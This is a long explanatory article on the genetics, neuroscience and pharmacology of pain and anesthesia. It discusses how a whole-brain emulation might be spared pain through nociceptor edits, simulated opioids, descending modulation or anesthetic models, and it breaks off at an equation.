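NTRK1 is the gene for a receptor that developing nociceptors need to respond to nerve growth factor, a protein that keeps them alive. People without a working receptor lack both nociceptors and the nerve supply to their sweat glands. They cannot cool themselves by sweating, and some die of overheating in early childhood. Many also have intellectual disabilities. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* notes that problems with automatic functions such as sweating are generally less prominent in people who lack Nav1.7. Because the deaths from overheating result from the inability to sweat, they are weak evidence of the danger of being without pain. Deleting only the nociceptors from an emulation would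 not affect sweating.

The Nav1.9 mutation shows that less current does not always mean less pain. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes two unrelated patients in whom this channel was too active. The extra current kept their nociceptors' voltage so high that the cells could not fire properly. People with this disorder also sweat heavily and itch, so the mutation would be a bad edit to copy. A detailed nociceptor model should still reproduce its effect on firing, whereas a simple threshold model would wrongly predict more spikes because its firing always increases with current.

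Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, came to researchers' attention in her sixties, when she needed hardly any pain relief after a hand operation that most people find very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, found that she lacked a stretch of DNA in a region now called FAAH-OUT. This region lies next to the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Cameron had unusually high levels of anandamide. She also reported feeling very little anxiety or fear and tending to forget things.

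These traits plausibly have a common cause. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* lists pain, anxiety, memory and wound healing among the functions that cannabis-like molecules influence. A modeler who copied Cameron's chemistry might relieve the cook's worry about lost wages as well as the pain of the burn, whereas no edit to nociceptors could relieve the worry. But copying her chemistry would also change the emulation's memory and temperament, and it would require a map of cannabinoid receptors throughout the brain. Cameron is only one person, so her low anxiety could have another cause.

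### An opioid blocker partly restores sensation

The body's own opioids may contribute to the painlessness of people who lack Nav1.7. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, tested a 39-year-old woman without the channel. They fired ten nine-millisecond laser pulses at her forearm, hot enough to excite nociceptors without touching her. She noticed none of them before treatment or during a saline infusion. During an infusion of naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, she noticed 80%, almost as many as three healthy people of similar age did.

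With naloxone, the woman could also feel heat that lasted 25 seconds, and she mentioned pain in a leg she had broken several times. The experimenter did not know which infusion she was receiving. But the pulse test measured whether she detected the heat, not whether it hurt, so her remark about the leg is the better evidence that her pain had returned.

Minett and colleagues found a possible explanation in mice. The endings of sensory neurons without Nav1.7 contained more than twice the normal amount of met-enkephalin, an opioid that the nervous system makes. Naloxone brought sensitivity to heat and pressure close to normal in mice without Nav1.7, but it did not affect ordinary mice.

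MacDonald and colleagues then recorded from sensory neurons in living mice to find where the signal stops. Most nociceptors without Nav1.7 still fired normally. About the same share of the responding neurons reacted to harmful heat as in other mice, though fewer reacted to a pinch. The main problem was in the spinal cord, where the nociceptors released too little glutamate, the transmitter that excites the next neurons. In spinal cord slices, triggering release took a current of 279 microamperes in the incoming nerve for normal mice and 891 for mice without the channel. In a separate comparison, naloxone lowered the current needed from 690 to 302 microamperes.

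Naloxone injected around the spinal cord reversed 76% of the mice's insensitivity to heat. A version of the drug that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect. On this account, the nociceptors detect the burn and carry the signal as far as the spinal cord, where opioids block most of it at the first synapse.

MacDonald and colleagues also tested two men who lacked Nav1.7. Naloxone greatly increased one man's sensitivity to heat but not the other's. As a teenager, the second man had begun to feel a tingling when something hot or sharp was harming him, and he had learned to use it to avoid injury. Above 42°C the tingling grew stronger with the heat, but it was never unpleasant. A useful warning that doesn't hurt is close to what modelers want. However, he did not have it as a young child, and nobody knows how to reproduce it.

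### Do opioids really explain it?

In *Nav1.7 is essential for nociceptor action potentials in the mouse* (2023), Deng, Dourado and colleagues reject the opioid explanation. They found extra enkephalin only in a class of neurons that detect light touch, and concluded that it played no part in the animals' insensitivity to pain. In their experiments, the slow-conducting C fibers could not start spikes properly without Nav1.7, which would be enough to explain the loss of pain.

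McDermott's three patients had a different deficit. The researchers recorded from 38 C fibers in a nerve in the patients' legs and found no nociceptors, which normally make up about 60% of the C fibers in that nerve. The patients also had almost no nerve endings in the outer layer of their skin. Cox and colleagues had found normal nerves in two of the children, so the endings may die back with age, although McDermott's paper cites a two-year-old who had already lost many of them. Naloxone did not make neurons of the patients' type any easier to excite in a dish.

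None of these explanations seems complete. If the woman Minett tested had lost all her working nociceptors, naloxone could not have let her feel the laser. If opioids alone explained the insensitivity, the second man should have responded too. The human evidence also comes from only three people, and John Wood of University College London co-wrote both human naloxone studies.

Iseppon and colleagues, another team that includes Wood, propose that the results depend on when the channel disappears. Mice that lose Nav1.7 before birth have time to adapt. Their sensory neurons contain more of two other sodium channels, Nav1.1 and Nav1.2, which may keep them firing, while opioids block the signal in the spinal cord. Mice that lose Nav1.7 as adults don't make these adjustments. Their nociceptors become harder to excite, and opioids appear to play no role. This explanation would reconcile many of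 the findings, though Deng and colleagues do not limit their conclusion to adult mice.

The changes extend beyond the nociceptors. Spinal neurons seem to get some of their Nav1.7 from the sensory neurons that connect to them, and *Sensory neuron–derived NaV1.7 contributes to dorsal horn neuron excitability* reports that this supply helps the spinal neurons fire. Deleting the channel from sensory neurons therefore also makes the spinal neurons fire less readily. Less is known about the brain, but Salomons and colleagues scanned two people born unable to feel pain and found that their brains still responded to a sharp jab.

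### Blocking the channels in adults

The families without Nav1.7 made the channel look like an ideal target for painkillers, and several companies developed drugs to block it, with disappointing results. *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* calls the blockers very weak analgesics and suggests that a partial block cannot reproduce the effects of losing the gene. For example, if losing Nav1.7 from birth halved the number of spikes that reach the spinal cord, and the extra opioids then let only a fifth of the remaining signal across the first synapse, 10% of the original signal would get through. A drug that halved the spikes without increasing the opioids would leave 50%.

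Stronger blockers disrupt the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure, because those nerves also use Nav1.7. According to *Sensory neuron sodium channels as pain targets*, no dose of these drugs relieves pain without dangerous side effects. People born without the channel don't have these side effects, probably because other channels compensate during development.

Nav1.8 has proved a better target, since it occurs almost entirely in sensory neurons. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a Nav1.8 blocker made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals, for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. Vertex had tested it in two large trials, one after tummy tucks and one after bunion surgery. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 for 48 hours, and their ratings averaged about 1 point lower with suzetrigine than with a placebo after a tummy tuck, and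 0.6 points lower after bunion surgery. A standard combination of an opioid and acetaminophen worked about as well as suzetrigine after a tummy tuck and better after bunion surgery.

Results from 2026 are encouraging but don't suggest anything like the insensitivity of Cox's families. *Could Suzetrigine Help Patients Avoid Opioid Refills After Knee Replacement?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026) describes a study of people who took suzetrigine with other painkillers after knee replacement. They were less likely than earlier patients to need an opioid refill within two weeks, and more likely to have stopped opioids by six weeks. The comparison is weak because other aspects of care may have changed. In *Who Benefits Most From Suzetrigine* (2026), a coauthor of the study says using fewer opioids can be worthwhile even if pain scores do not improve. *Selective Sodium Channel Blocker Shows Promise for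 Acute Pain* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that a Nav1.8 blocker relieved acute pain in a mid-stage trial.

A faithful simulation of suzetrigine would presumably provide the same modest relief. Some pain, such as bone pain, can occur without Nav1.7 or Nav1.8, so other channels must be able to carry the signal.

### Removing the signals from an adult emulation

Modelers can avoid the drug companies' main difficulties by blocking a channel completely and only in nociceptors, so the emulation's blood pressure and sense of smell need not change. They can also stop nociceptors from firing at all, whichever channels those cells use, or leave the incoming fibers inactive if they have emulated only the brain. It then hardly matters whether opioids or silent nociceptors explain the families' insensitivity, because there is no signal for opioids to suppress.

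The mechanism matters if modelers copy the mutation instead of silencing the nociceptors. Setting Nav1.7's conductance to zero in a nervous system scanned from an adult would imitate a mouse that lost the channel in adulthood. Few models include the gene activity that might raise opioid levels over the following weeks. The emulated nociceptors would be harder to excite, but a severe injury might still make some fire. Silencing them outright would be simpler and more reliable.

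After either edit, an emulation of an ordinary adult would still differ from someone who had never felt pain. The cook's brain learned from earlier burns, and an emulation would keep those memories and the fear of being burned again. If the cook had chronic back pain when the brain was scanned, the emulation would also keep any synaptic changes the pain had caused, so the back pain might continue.

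Someone who has never felt pain can still have the capacity for it. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had no working Nav1.7 and had gone through childhood with painless burns and fractures. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily called pain and that resembled the pain that follows nerve damage. She had never felt ordinary pain, so her nervous system could produce the experience without first learning it from painful injuries. The case of the woman whose broken leg hurt under naloxone supports the same conclusion.

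Researchers could avoid some of the learned pain by scanning a mouse that had lacked Nav1.7 in its sensory neurons since before birth. The emulation would have no memories of being hurt, and its spinal cord would have developed with weak nociceptive input. But it would be a copy of an unusual mouse, so experiments on it might give misleading results about ordinary mice. Modelers would still have to keep the nociceptive fibers inactive, since an edit that weakened the emulation's opioid signaling could let it feel pain.

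## Could an emulation use the brain's own pain control?

An emulated mammal could probably use its brain's own system for reducing pain, if the model included enough of the brain's chemistry and either a spinal cord or a good substitute. Living animals activate this system while awake and moving around, so it might relieve an emulation's pain and still leave the emulation useful for experiments. The main danger is that the same system can also make pain worse, so a badly judged edit could increase the emulation's pain.

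### Surgery on rats without anesthetics

In 1969 the psychologist David Reynolds opened the abdomens of rats without anesthetic while an electric current through part of the midbrain kept them from reacting. When he switched the current off, they responded to painful stimuli again. The brain's control over how strongly the spinal cord passes on nociceptive signals is called descending modulation. *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception* (Oikawa, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) traces research on it in mammals back to Reynolds's discovery.

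Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had already proposed such control in their 1965 gate control theory. In this theory, neurons in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord act as a gate between the nociceptors and the brain. Signals from touch fibers help close the gate, which would explain why rubbing a bumped elbow eases the pain. Signals from the brain can close it too. Almeida and Tavares (2026), in *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States*, credit the theory with the idea that the spinal cord can adjust nociceptive signals instead of just relaying them. Parts of Melzack and Wall's proposed wiring turned out to be wrong, but Reynolds's experiments on rats suggested that the brain could close the gate almost completely.

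### From the midbrain to the spinal cord

The best-studied route starts in the periaqueductal gray, the area of the midbrain that Reynolds stimulated. It receives signals from the cingulate and prefrontal cortex, the insula, the amygdala and the hypothalamus, so fear, attention and expectation can all influence it. It connects to the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), a small area low in the brainstem whose neurons send fibers down to the dorsal horn. Chen and Heinricher (2022) report in *Shifting the Balance* that a current of 10 microamperes or less in the RVM is enough to profoundly reduce nociception.

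The RVM contains OFF-cells, which weaken nociceptive signals, and ON-cells, which strengthen them. As heat builds up under a rat's paw, the OFF-cells stop firing a few hundred milliseconds before the rat pulls the paw away, and the ON-cells start firing just afterward. This state can last for seconds or many minutes, and it makes the rat react faster to the next stimulus. If a drug keeps the OFF-cells firing, the rat may not react at all. Nobody knows the role of the RVM's NEUTRAL-cells, which don't respond to painful stimuli.

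Chen and Heinricher describe the system as adjusting both the threshold and the gain of nociceptive transmission. In a simple model:

signal to the brain = gain × (input − threshold)

The signal is zero when the input is below the threshold. The numbers in the table are invented, with an input of 10 for a burn and 1.5 for a warm plate.

| Cells in control | Threshold | Gain | Signal from burn | Signal from warm plate |
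|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-cells | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| ON-cells | 1 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.75 |

When the ON-cells are in control, the burn produces a stronger signal and even the harmless plate produces a weak one. People under stress can likewise feel pain from things that normally don't hurt.

To reduce an emulation's pain, a modeler could keep the OFF-cells firing. They are hard to find because they lie among the other cells and have no known molecular marker. Most cells of all three kinds also release the same transmitter, GABA, so even a wiring map that identified transmitters would not distinguish them. The modeler might be able to distinguish them by their activity. ON-cells and OFF-cells take turns firing even when nothing hurts, so the modeler could look for two alternating groups without injuring the emulation. ON-cells also have mu-opioid receptors, which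 would identify their group.

An emulation of the brain alone lacks the spinal cord, where the RVM mainly acts. The modelers' software would have to read the RVM's activity and adjust the incoming nociceptive signals accordingly. Chen and Heinricher say that exactly how the RVM's output acts on dorsal horn circuits is still an open question, so the modelers would have to guess how to make this adjustment. Pain from the face is an exception because its signals enter through the brainstem, where the RVM controls them. If the modelers have left the incoming fibers inactive, the descending system has no incoming signals to reduce.

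### Writing an opioid into the equations

Morphine relieves pain partly by acting on this system. It binds to the same receptors as the body's own (endogenous) opioids. According to *Psycho-Neuro-Endocrine-Immunological Basis of the Placebo Effect*, an activated receptor splits a protein inside the cell into parts that let more potassium flow out and less calcium flow in. The loss of potassium lowers the cell's voltage, which makes the cell harder to excite. Nerve endings need calcium to release their transmitter, so with less calcium they release less transmitter.

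A modeler could start with the standard equation for how a drug occupies its receptors:

d = c / (c + K)

Here c is the concentration of the opioid around the cell, and K is the concentration that occupies half of the receptors. The effect d runs from 0 to 1. For a neuron with opioid receptors, the modeler would add a potassium term to the integrate-and-fire equation from the fly model:

dvᵢ/dt = (E − vᵢ + gᵢ + k × d × (P − vᵢ)) / T

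P, about −90 mV, is the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing, and k is the greatest strength of the potassium current relative to the cell's ordinary leak. For a synapse from neuron j, whose endings have opioid receptors, the modeler would reduce the weight:

new wⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢ × (1 − r × d)

where r is the largest fraction by which the opioid can cut release.

Suppose the dose occupies half of the receptors, so d is 0.5, and k is 0.4. With the fly model's other values, the neuron's resting voltage falls from −52 mV to about −58 mV. Before the dose, two neurons with 100 synapses each could make this cell fire by firing together. Now they raise its voltage only to about −50 mV, below the threshold of −45 mV. Making the cell fire now takes about twice as many simultaneous inputs, so a bad enough burn could still do it.

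If the receptors are on the incoming nerve endings instead, and r is 0.8, each synapse keeps 60% of its strength. The same two neurons then raise the voltage by 5.2 mV rather than 8.7 mV, and again the cell doesn't fire. These numbers only illustrate the method. Flies have no opioid receptors, so modelers would have to measure k and r in mammals.

Opioids can excite some neurons by inhibiting others. *Opioid Receptor-Mediated Regulation of Neurotransmission in the Brain* reports that in the RVM, opioids that act on mu receptors directly inhibit ON-cells but have no direct effect on OFF-cells, which become more active only because of changes elsewhere. If an emulation's wiring and receptor map were right, a modeler could change only the cells that have receptors, and the OFF-cells would become more active as a result.

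Simulating morphine differs from strengthening the brain's own opioid signals. *Single-neuron projectome-guided analysis reveals the neural circuit mechanism underlying endogenous opioid antinociception* cites evidence that the two kinds of relief involve different neurons in inflammatory pain. A drug also reaches receptors throughout the brain, including those that affect learning and social behavior, whereas neurons release the brain's own opioids in particular places.

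### Relief from expecting relief

Placebo analgesia shows that the brain can reduce pain without any drug. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields studied people who had just had teeth removed. Some felt better after a placebo but reported more pain after receiving naloxone, which blocks opioids. This suggested that the placebo had worked by releasing the patients' own opioids.

Later brain scans gave some support to this idea. *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia* describes an experiment in which volunteers received a painful salt-water injection in a jaw muscle and then a placebo painkiller. A radioactive tracer that competes with the brain's own opioids showed opioid activity in the prefrontal cortex and the front of the cingulate cortex. But *Naltrexone during pain conditioning* points out that naloxone blocked placebo relief only partly in some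 studies and not at all in others, so opioids are probably not the only mechanism.

Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, designed a version of the experiment for mice, using two connected chambers with different visual cues. For the first three days, both floors were comfortably warm, at 30°C. For the next three, each mouse started on a painfully hot floor, at 48°C, and could escape to the other chamber, still at 30°C. On the seventh day, both floors were at 48°C. Trained mice entered the second chamber and took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The effect lasted about 45 seconds, and naloxone abolished it.

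The team traced the effect to neurons that run from the front of the cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay in the brainstem that sends signals to the cerebellum. Nobody had established a role for this nucleus in pain. Over the days of training, the neurons became more active as the mice crossed into the second chamber, but they did not respond significantly to heat or pinches. Blocking the pathway with light removed much of the relief. In untrained mice, activating it made the animals slower to pull their paws off a hot plate, and blocking it made them quicker.

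Some neurons in the cerebellum also became more active when the mice expected relief. How the cerebellum reduces pain is unknown, though it may act through the periaqueductal gray. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons, so modelers short of computing power might leave it out, and the emulation would then lack part of this pathway.

The relief was narrow. When the team closed the opening between the chambers, trained mice reacted equally soon in both. Outside the apparatus, they were as sensitive to heat, pressure and an irritant as untrained mice. UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* reports that a different training method worked more broadly, reducing several types of pain, including pain from injuries that happened after training. In that study, experiments with light-activated naloxone showed that placebo and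 morphine relief both depended on opioid signals in the periaqueductal gray.

Training an emulated mouse as Chen's team did would mean repeatedly putting it on a painfully hot floor, and the training would not work if the model's synapses had fixed strengths. Scanning a mouse that had already been trained would avoid both problems, but if the relief lasted only 45 seconds, most experiments would outlast it. Activating the pathway directly looks better because it worked in mice without training. But it only delayed their reactions, so it would probably leave an emulation with some pain.

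### Copying morphine's effect in the cingulate cortex

In January 2026, Oswell and colleagues published a study in Nature that comes closer to what a modeler would want. They aimed to reproduce part of morphine's effect by inhibiting only certain neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex. This is the area where suggestions under hypnosis changed activity along with unpleasantness. Gregory Corder, a senior author who had earlier helped find the pain-related neurons in the mouse amygdala, said in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Non-Addictive Pain Relief* that opioid receptors in this area are necessary and sufficient for an important part of morphine's pain relief.

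The team wanted a better measure of pain than how quickly a mouse pulls its paw away. They filmed mice moving freely and used a deep-learning system to find patterns of natural behavior that accompany pain and change when an analgesic relieves it. They combined these patterns with brain recordings to identify the neurons morphine acts on. They then used a virus to deliver a gene for an inhibitory receptor, along with a stretch of DNA designed to activate the gene only in opioid-responsive cells. A non-opioid drug switched the receptor on.

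Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) reports that the gene therapy gave lasting relief without affecting normal sensation or activating the reward pathways that can lead to addiction. An emulation would not need the therapy's virus or drug, because the modeler could inhibit the same cells directly. This would require a receptor map of only one area of cortex.

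It is less clear how much suffering the edit would prevent. The researchers reproduced only part of morphine's effect. Roger still found pain extremely unpleasant decades after losing almost all of his anterior cingulate cortex. Natural behavior is more informative than a reflex, but a mouse might tend its injury less because it had lost initiative, as with cingulotomy, rather than because it was suffering less.

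### When the system makes pain worse

The descending system evolved to increase pain as well as relieve it. An injured animal may survive by ignoring a wound while it escapes and protecting the wound once it is safe. Intense fear activates the OFF-cells through the amygdala, while mild stress, such as a puff of air in a rodent's face, can increase pain through the ON-cells. Frightening an emulation to relieve its pain would replace one kind of suffering with another. Eating also shifts the balance toward the OFF-cells and is much kinder, but the relief is modest.

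The strength of an edit can determine whether it increases or reduces pain. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* describes an experiment in which weak stimulation of the RVM made rats react more to painful stimuli and stronger stimulation made them react less. A cautious modeler who started with weak stimulation might therefore increase the emulation's pain.

The effect of blocking the RVM also depends on how long ago the injury happened. When researchers inflame a rat's paw, ON-cells dominate for several hours, and blocking the RVM during that time reverses the increased sensitivity. Days later, ON-cells and OFF-cells alternate again, and blocking the RVM can make the paw more sensitive. Chen and Heinricher also describe rats that had not become abnormally sensitive to touch after a nerve injury. Blocking the RVM made them sensitive, and they avoided the place where it had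 been done, which suggests that it was unpleasant. Their descending system had apparently been suppressing pain that the injury would otherwise have caused.

Other descending routes can also change their effect. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem neurons that release noradrenaline, normally helps reduce pain. *Scientists identify brain's brake that shuts off chronic pain* (Wegorzewska, 2026) reports that nerve damage can turn the locus coeruleus into a source of chronic pain. The researchers think chronic pain may weaken the mu-opioid receptors that normally restrain these neurons. Activating the locus coeruleus might therefore relieve pain in an emulation of a healthy mouse but worsen it in an emulation of one with nerve damage.

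### Tolerance to a simulated opioid

People who take opioids repeatedly often need larger doses to get the same relief, and long use can make them more sensitive to pain. Both effects depend on changes in cells and circuits. A model whose receptors and synapses never changed would develop neither effect, so the same dose would keep working equally well. An emulation that reproduced these changes might need increasing doses.

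Resetting the emulation's receptors between doses might not prevent tolerance, because tolerance is partly learned. In *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance* (2025), Perez, Mineur and colleagues trained mice to become tolerant to opioids in a particular setting. Fentanyl, a strong opioid, quieted neurons in the cingulate cortex of mice new to opioids, but not of tolerant mice in the setting where they expected the drug. Silencing the tolerant mice's cingulate cortex in that setting restored the pain relief. Activating the neurons linked to tolerance made the mice tolerant in a different setting too. Modelers could restore the whole emulation from a copy saved before the first dose, but that would also erase everything else it had learned since.

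### Signals that a wiring map leaves out

Endogenous opioids are neuropeptides, which often drift through the fluid between cells to neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Even a complete wiring map does not show these connections.

Scientists know most about such signals in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) combined data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which neurons have each receptor and which neuropeptides activate it. They counted two neurons as connected if one could release a neuropeptide that the other could detect and their fibers ran close enough together. Even under a strict limit on distance, neuropeptides connected 34% of all possible pairs, whereas synapses connected 2.5%. Of the pairs connected by neuropeptides, about 5% also had a synapse. One type of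 neuron has no chemical synapses at all but exchanges neuropeptide signals with much of the nervous system.

This map shows which signals are possible, but not which ones the worm uses or how strong they are. Experiments suggest that the missing signals matter. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that when researchers activated individual neurons in the worm, the other neurons' responses differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because of neuropeptides. The paper also notes that neuropeptides may spread less effectively in larger brains, so the problem may be smaller for an emulated mouse than for an emulated worm. Still, most neurons in a mouse's cortex seem to make several neuropeptides and have receptors for several.

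To include opioids that spread this way, a modeler could divide the brain into small volumes and track the opioid concentration in each as neurons release the opioid and enzymes break it down. That concentration would be c in the receptor equation. The modeler would need to know which cells release the opioid, how much they release and how fast it disappears.

Leaving out these signals could make an emulation suffer more than the original animal. After an injury heals, an animal's nociceptive pathways can stay oversensitive while its own opioids and descending inhibition keep its behavior normal. Drugs that block opioid receptors can make the animal hypersensitive again. If researchers scanned a mouse in this state and modeled its oversensitive synapses but not its opioids, the emulation might be in pain from the moment it started running. Modelers could reduce this risk by choosing animals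 with no history of injury.

### Pain control in insects

An emulated fly could not use opioids, because insects have no genes for opioid peptides or their receptors. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka, 2022) argues that insects probably control nociception from the brain by other means. For example, hunger makes flies jump less in response to harmful heat, but not if their heads have been removed. Whether bumblebees put up with a harmful stimulus to reach sugar depends on whether richer sugar is available elsewhere.

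Gibbons and colleagues think such control makes it plausible that insects feel pain. This is weak evidence, because a brain could adjust an animal's reactions without producing any experience. They also note that, in people, some conditions change reported pain but not reflexes, and others do the reverse.

A year later, Oikawa and colleagues identified one descending pathway in fly larvae. Larvae that lacked the neuropeptide drosulfakinin rolled sooner when researchers touched them with a 42°C probe. Only two pairs of neurons, both in the brain, seem to make drosulfakinin. One of its receptors works in the Goro neurons, the pair that triggers the roll, and these neurons responded more strongly to harmful heat when they lacked the receptor. In mammals, the related neuropeptide cholecystokinin counteracts opioids in the pathway from the periaqueductal gray to the spinal cord, but it reduces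 nociception through another pathway. A modeler therefore can't assume that related molecules do the same job in different animals.

Increasing drosulfakinin's effect on Goro, like silencing Goro, would make the larva roll less without stopping nociceptive signals from reaching its brain. The Basin neurons, which have neither of the known drosulfakinin receptors, would still send them. *Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila* describes what may be a better candidate, a pathway through which sugar-sensing neurons in the brain reduce nociception. If this pathway acts at the periphery, as the title indicates, it would weaken nociceptive signals before they reached Goro or the brain.

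## How do general anesthetics work, and can their effects be simulated?

General anesthetics change how ion channels and synapses work, and these small changes stop brain regions from communicating normally. Models can already imitate some of these changes and reproduce several of the brain rhythms found in anesthetized people, but no model reproduces everything an anesthetic does. Unlike the brain's own pain control, anesthesia suppresses most behavior, so modelers would need a good reason to simulate it.

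### Why not just pause the emulation?

The simplest way to spare an emulation pain during an operation is to pause the emulation. A simulated neuron changes only when the computer calculates its next state, so nothing happens in a paused emulation. If researchers want to remove an emulated mouse's leg, they can stop the program, edit the simulated body and restart the program. Pausing has no side effects and doesn't require choosing a dose.

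However, pausing only postpones pain. If researchers pause an emulated mouse halfway through a painful minute, it will still have 30 seconds of pain ahead of it when they resume. Some experiments also require the neurons to keep firing. To study how the spinal cord changes in the hour after a leg breaks, researchers have to simulate that hour, and without an anesthetic the mouse might be in pain throughout. They could pause only the brain, but the spinal cord would then lack the brain signals that normally adjust it. Researchers also need a running network to test a new anesthetic, or to compare the emulation with recordings from an anesthetized animal, which can differ greatly from recordings of the same animal awake.

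### What anesthetics act on

Propofol, the most widely used anesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. When GABA reaches a GABA-A receptor, the receptor opens a channel that lets chloride into the cell, which usually makes the cell less likely to fire. Propofol keeps the channel open for longer.

Volatile anesthetics such as isoflurane, which patients inhale, act on so many molecules that nobody knows which actions matter most. *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity* (Chang, Mazuera and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these drugs strengthen GABA-A receptors and receptors for glycine, another inhibitory transmitter, and weaken two kinds of excitatory receptor. The drugs also disrupt the release of transmitters and alter the leak of potassium through the membrane.

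Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to the excitatory transmitter glutamate. According to Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, dexmedetomidine blocks the release of noradrenaline. It does this by activating alpha-2 receptors. *Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness and awakening by antagonist* describes the drug as highly selective for these receptors, whereas most anesthetics act on several receptors.

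| Drug | Main known actions | Simplest edit to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Strengthens and prolongs inhibition at GABA-A receptors | Increase the inhibitory conductance and slow its decay |
| Isoflurane | Strengthens inhibitory receptors, weakens excitatory ones, disrupts transmitter release, alters potassium leak | Several edits at once, in unknown proportions |
| Ketamine | Blocks NMDA receptors | Weaken or shorten excitatory input |
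| Dexmedetomidine | Activates alpha-2 receptors | Reduce the output of neurons that release noradrenaline |

Dexmedetomidine has the narrowest target, but it would be one of the harder drugs to simulate because most current models leave out the slow chemical signaling that noradrenaline is part of.

### Propofol at a single synapse

Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, use a standard description of the current at an inhibitory synapse. For a single spike, it comes to:

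I = G × (E − v)

G = Q × e^(−t/τ)

I is the current into the receiving cell, and a negative current lowers the cell's voltage, v. The synapse pulls this voltage toward E, which is −80 mV. G is the conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the open channels. It jumps to Q when the inhibitory neuron fires and then fades. The time since the neuron fired is t, and a larger τ makes the conductance fade more slowly. In the undrugged model, Q is 5 nanosiemens (nS) and τ is 5 milliseconds.

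If v stays fixed, adding up the current over the whole event gives the total charge:

charge = Q × τ × (E − v)

Propofol changes Q and τ. Suppose a dose makes Q 1.5 times as large and doubles τ, while the cell's voltage stays at −60 mV.

| | No drug | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance at the start, Q | 5 nS | 7.5 nS |
| Decay time, τ | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Current at the start | −100 picoamperes | −150 picoamperes |
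| Conductance left after 10 ms | 0.7 nS | 2.8 nS |
| Total charge | −0.5 picocoulombs | −1.5 picocoulombs |

The charge triples because the current starts 50% larger and takes twice as long to decay (1.5 × 2 = 3). Much of the extra inhibition comes late. Ten milliseconds after the spike, the drugged synapse has about four times as much conductance left as it would without the drug, so an excitatory signal that arrives then is less likely to make the cell fire.

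In a running network, the effect would not be exactly threefold. Inhibition pulls v toward E, which reduces the current. Inhibitory neurons also inhibit one another, so propofol could also reduce their firing. If it cut their firing to a third, the cell would receive three times the charge from a third as many events, leaving its total inhibition unchanged. The equation for one synapse therefore can't predict what the brain will do.

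Some models would need new equations before they could include propofol. In the whole-brain fly model by Shiu and colleagues, excitatory and inhibitory inputs decay at the same rate, so a modeler would first have to give inhibitory inputs a separate decay time.

### From synapses to brain waves

Doctors can monitor anesthesia with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the combined electrical activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* describes how the EEG changes with the dose of propofol. A low dose sedates people and produces beta waves of 13 to 25 cycles per second (Hz). At doses high enough for surgery, large slow waves below 4 Hz appear across the scalp, and an alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz appears at the front.

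During the slow waves, cortical neurons fire in brief bursts separated by longer silences. If regions burst at different times, one may send a signal while the next is silent. Suppose each region is active 30% of the time, independently of the others. Any two regions would be active together 9% of the time, and any three less than 3% of the time. Signals could still circulate within a small area but would rarely reach distant regions.

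This would help explain why anesthetized brains still react to the outside world. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* reports that the first areas of cortex to receive a sensory signal may keep responding under propofol, while the signal no longer spreads properly or combines with feedback from higher areas. So if researchers cut the skin of an emulated mouse on simulated propofol, they should expect some nociceptive signals to reach its cortex, and those signals would not prove that the anesthetic had failed.

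Another complication is that stimulating the thalamus can reverse propofol's effects, as the title of the first of these papers indicates. Researchers might therefore wake an anesthetized emulation if they activated its thalamic neurons, perhaps to trace a nociceptive pathway.

Other anesthetics also change the timing between regions. MIT's *Different anesthetics, same result* describes a study in which ketamine and dexmedetomidine both shifted brain waves out of step within each half of the brain and brought the two halves more into step with each other. This surprised the researchers, because people often think anesthesia simply disconnects parts of the brain.

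### How quickly the brain recovers from a disturbance

Anesthetics may also make brain activity less stable, meaning that it takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance. Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues (2024), in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, recorded from about 250 electrodes in four areas of the cortex in two macaques, and played tones as the monkeys lost and regained consciousness. When the monkeys were awake, their brain activity settled within half a second of a tone ending. Under propofol it was still disturbed at that point, and the researchers estimated that recovery took nearly twice as long.

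The simplest equation for such a recovery is:

dx/dt = −λx

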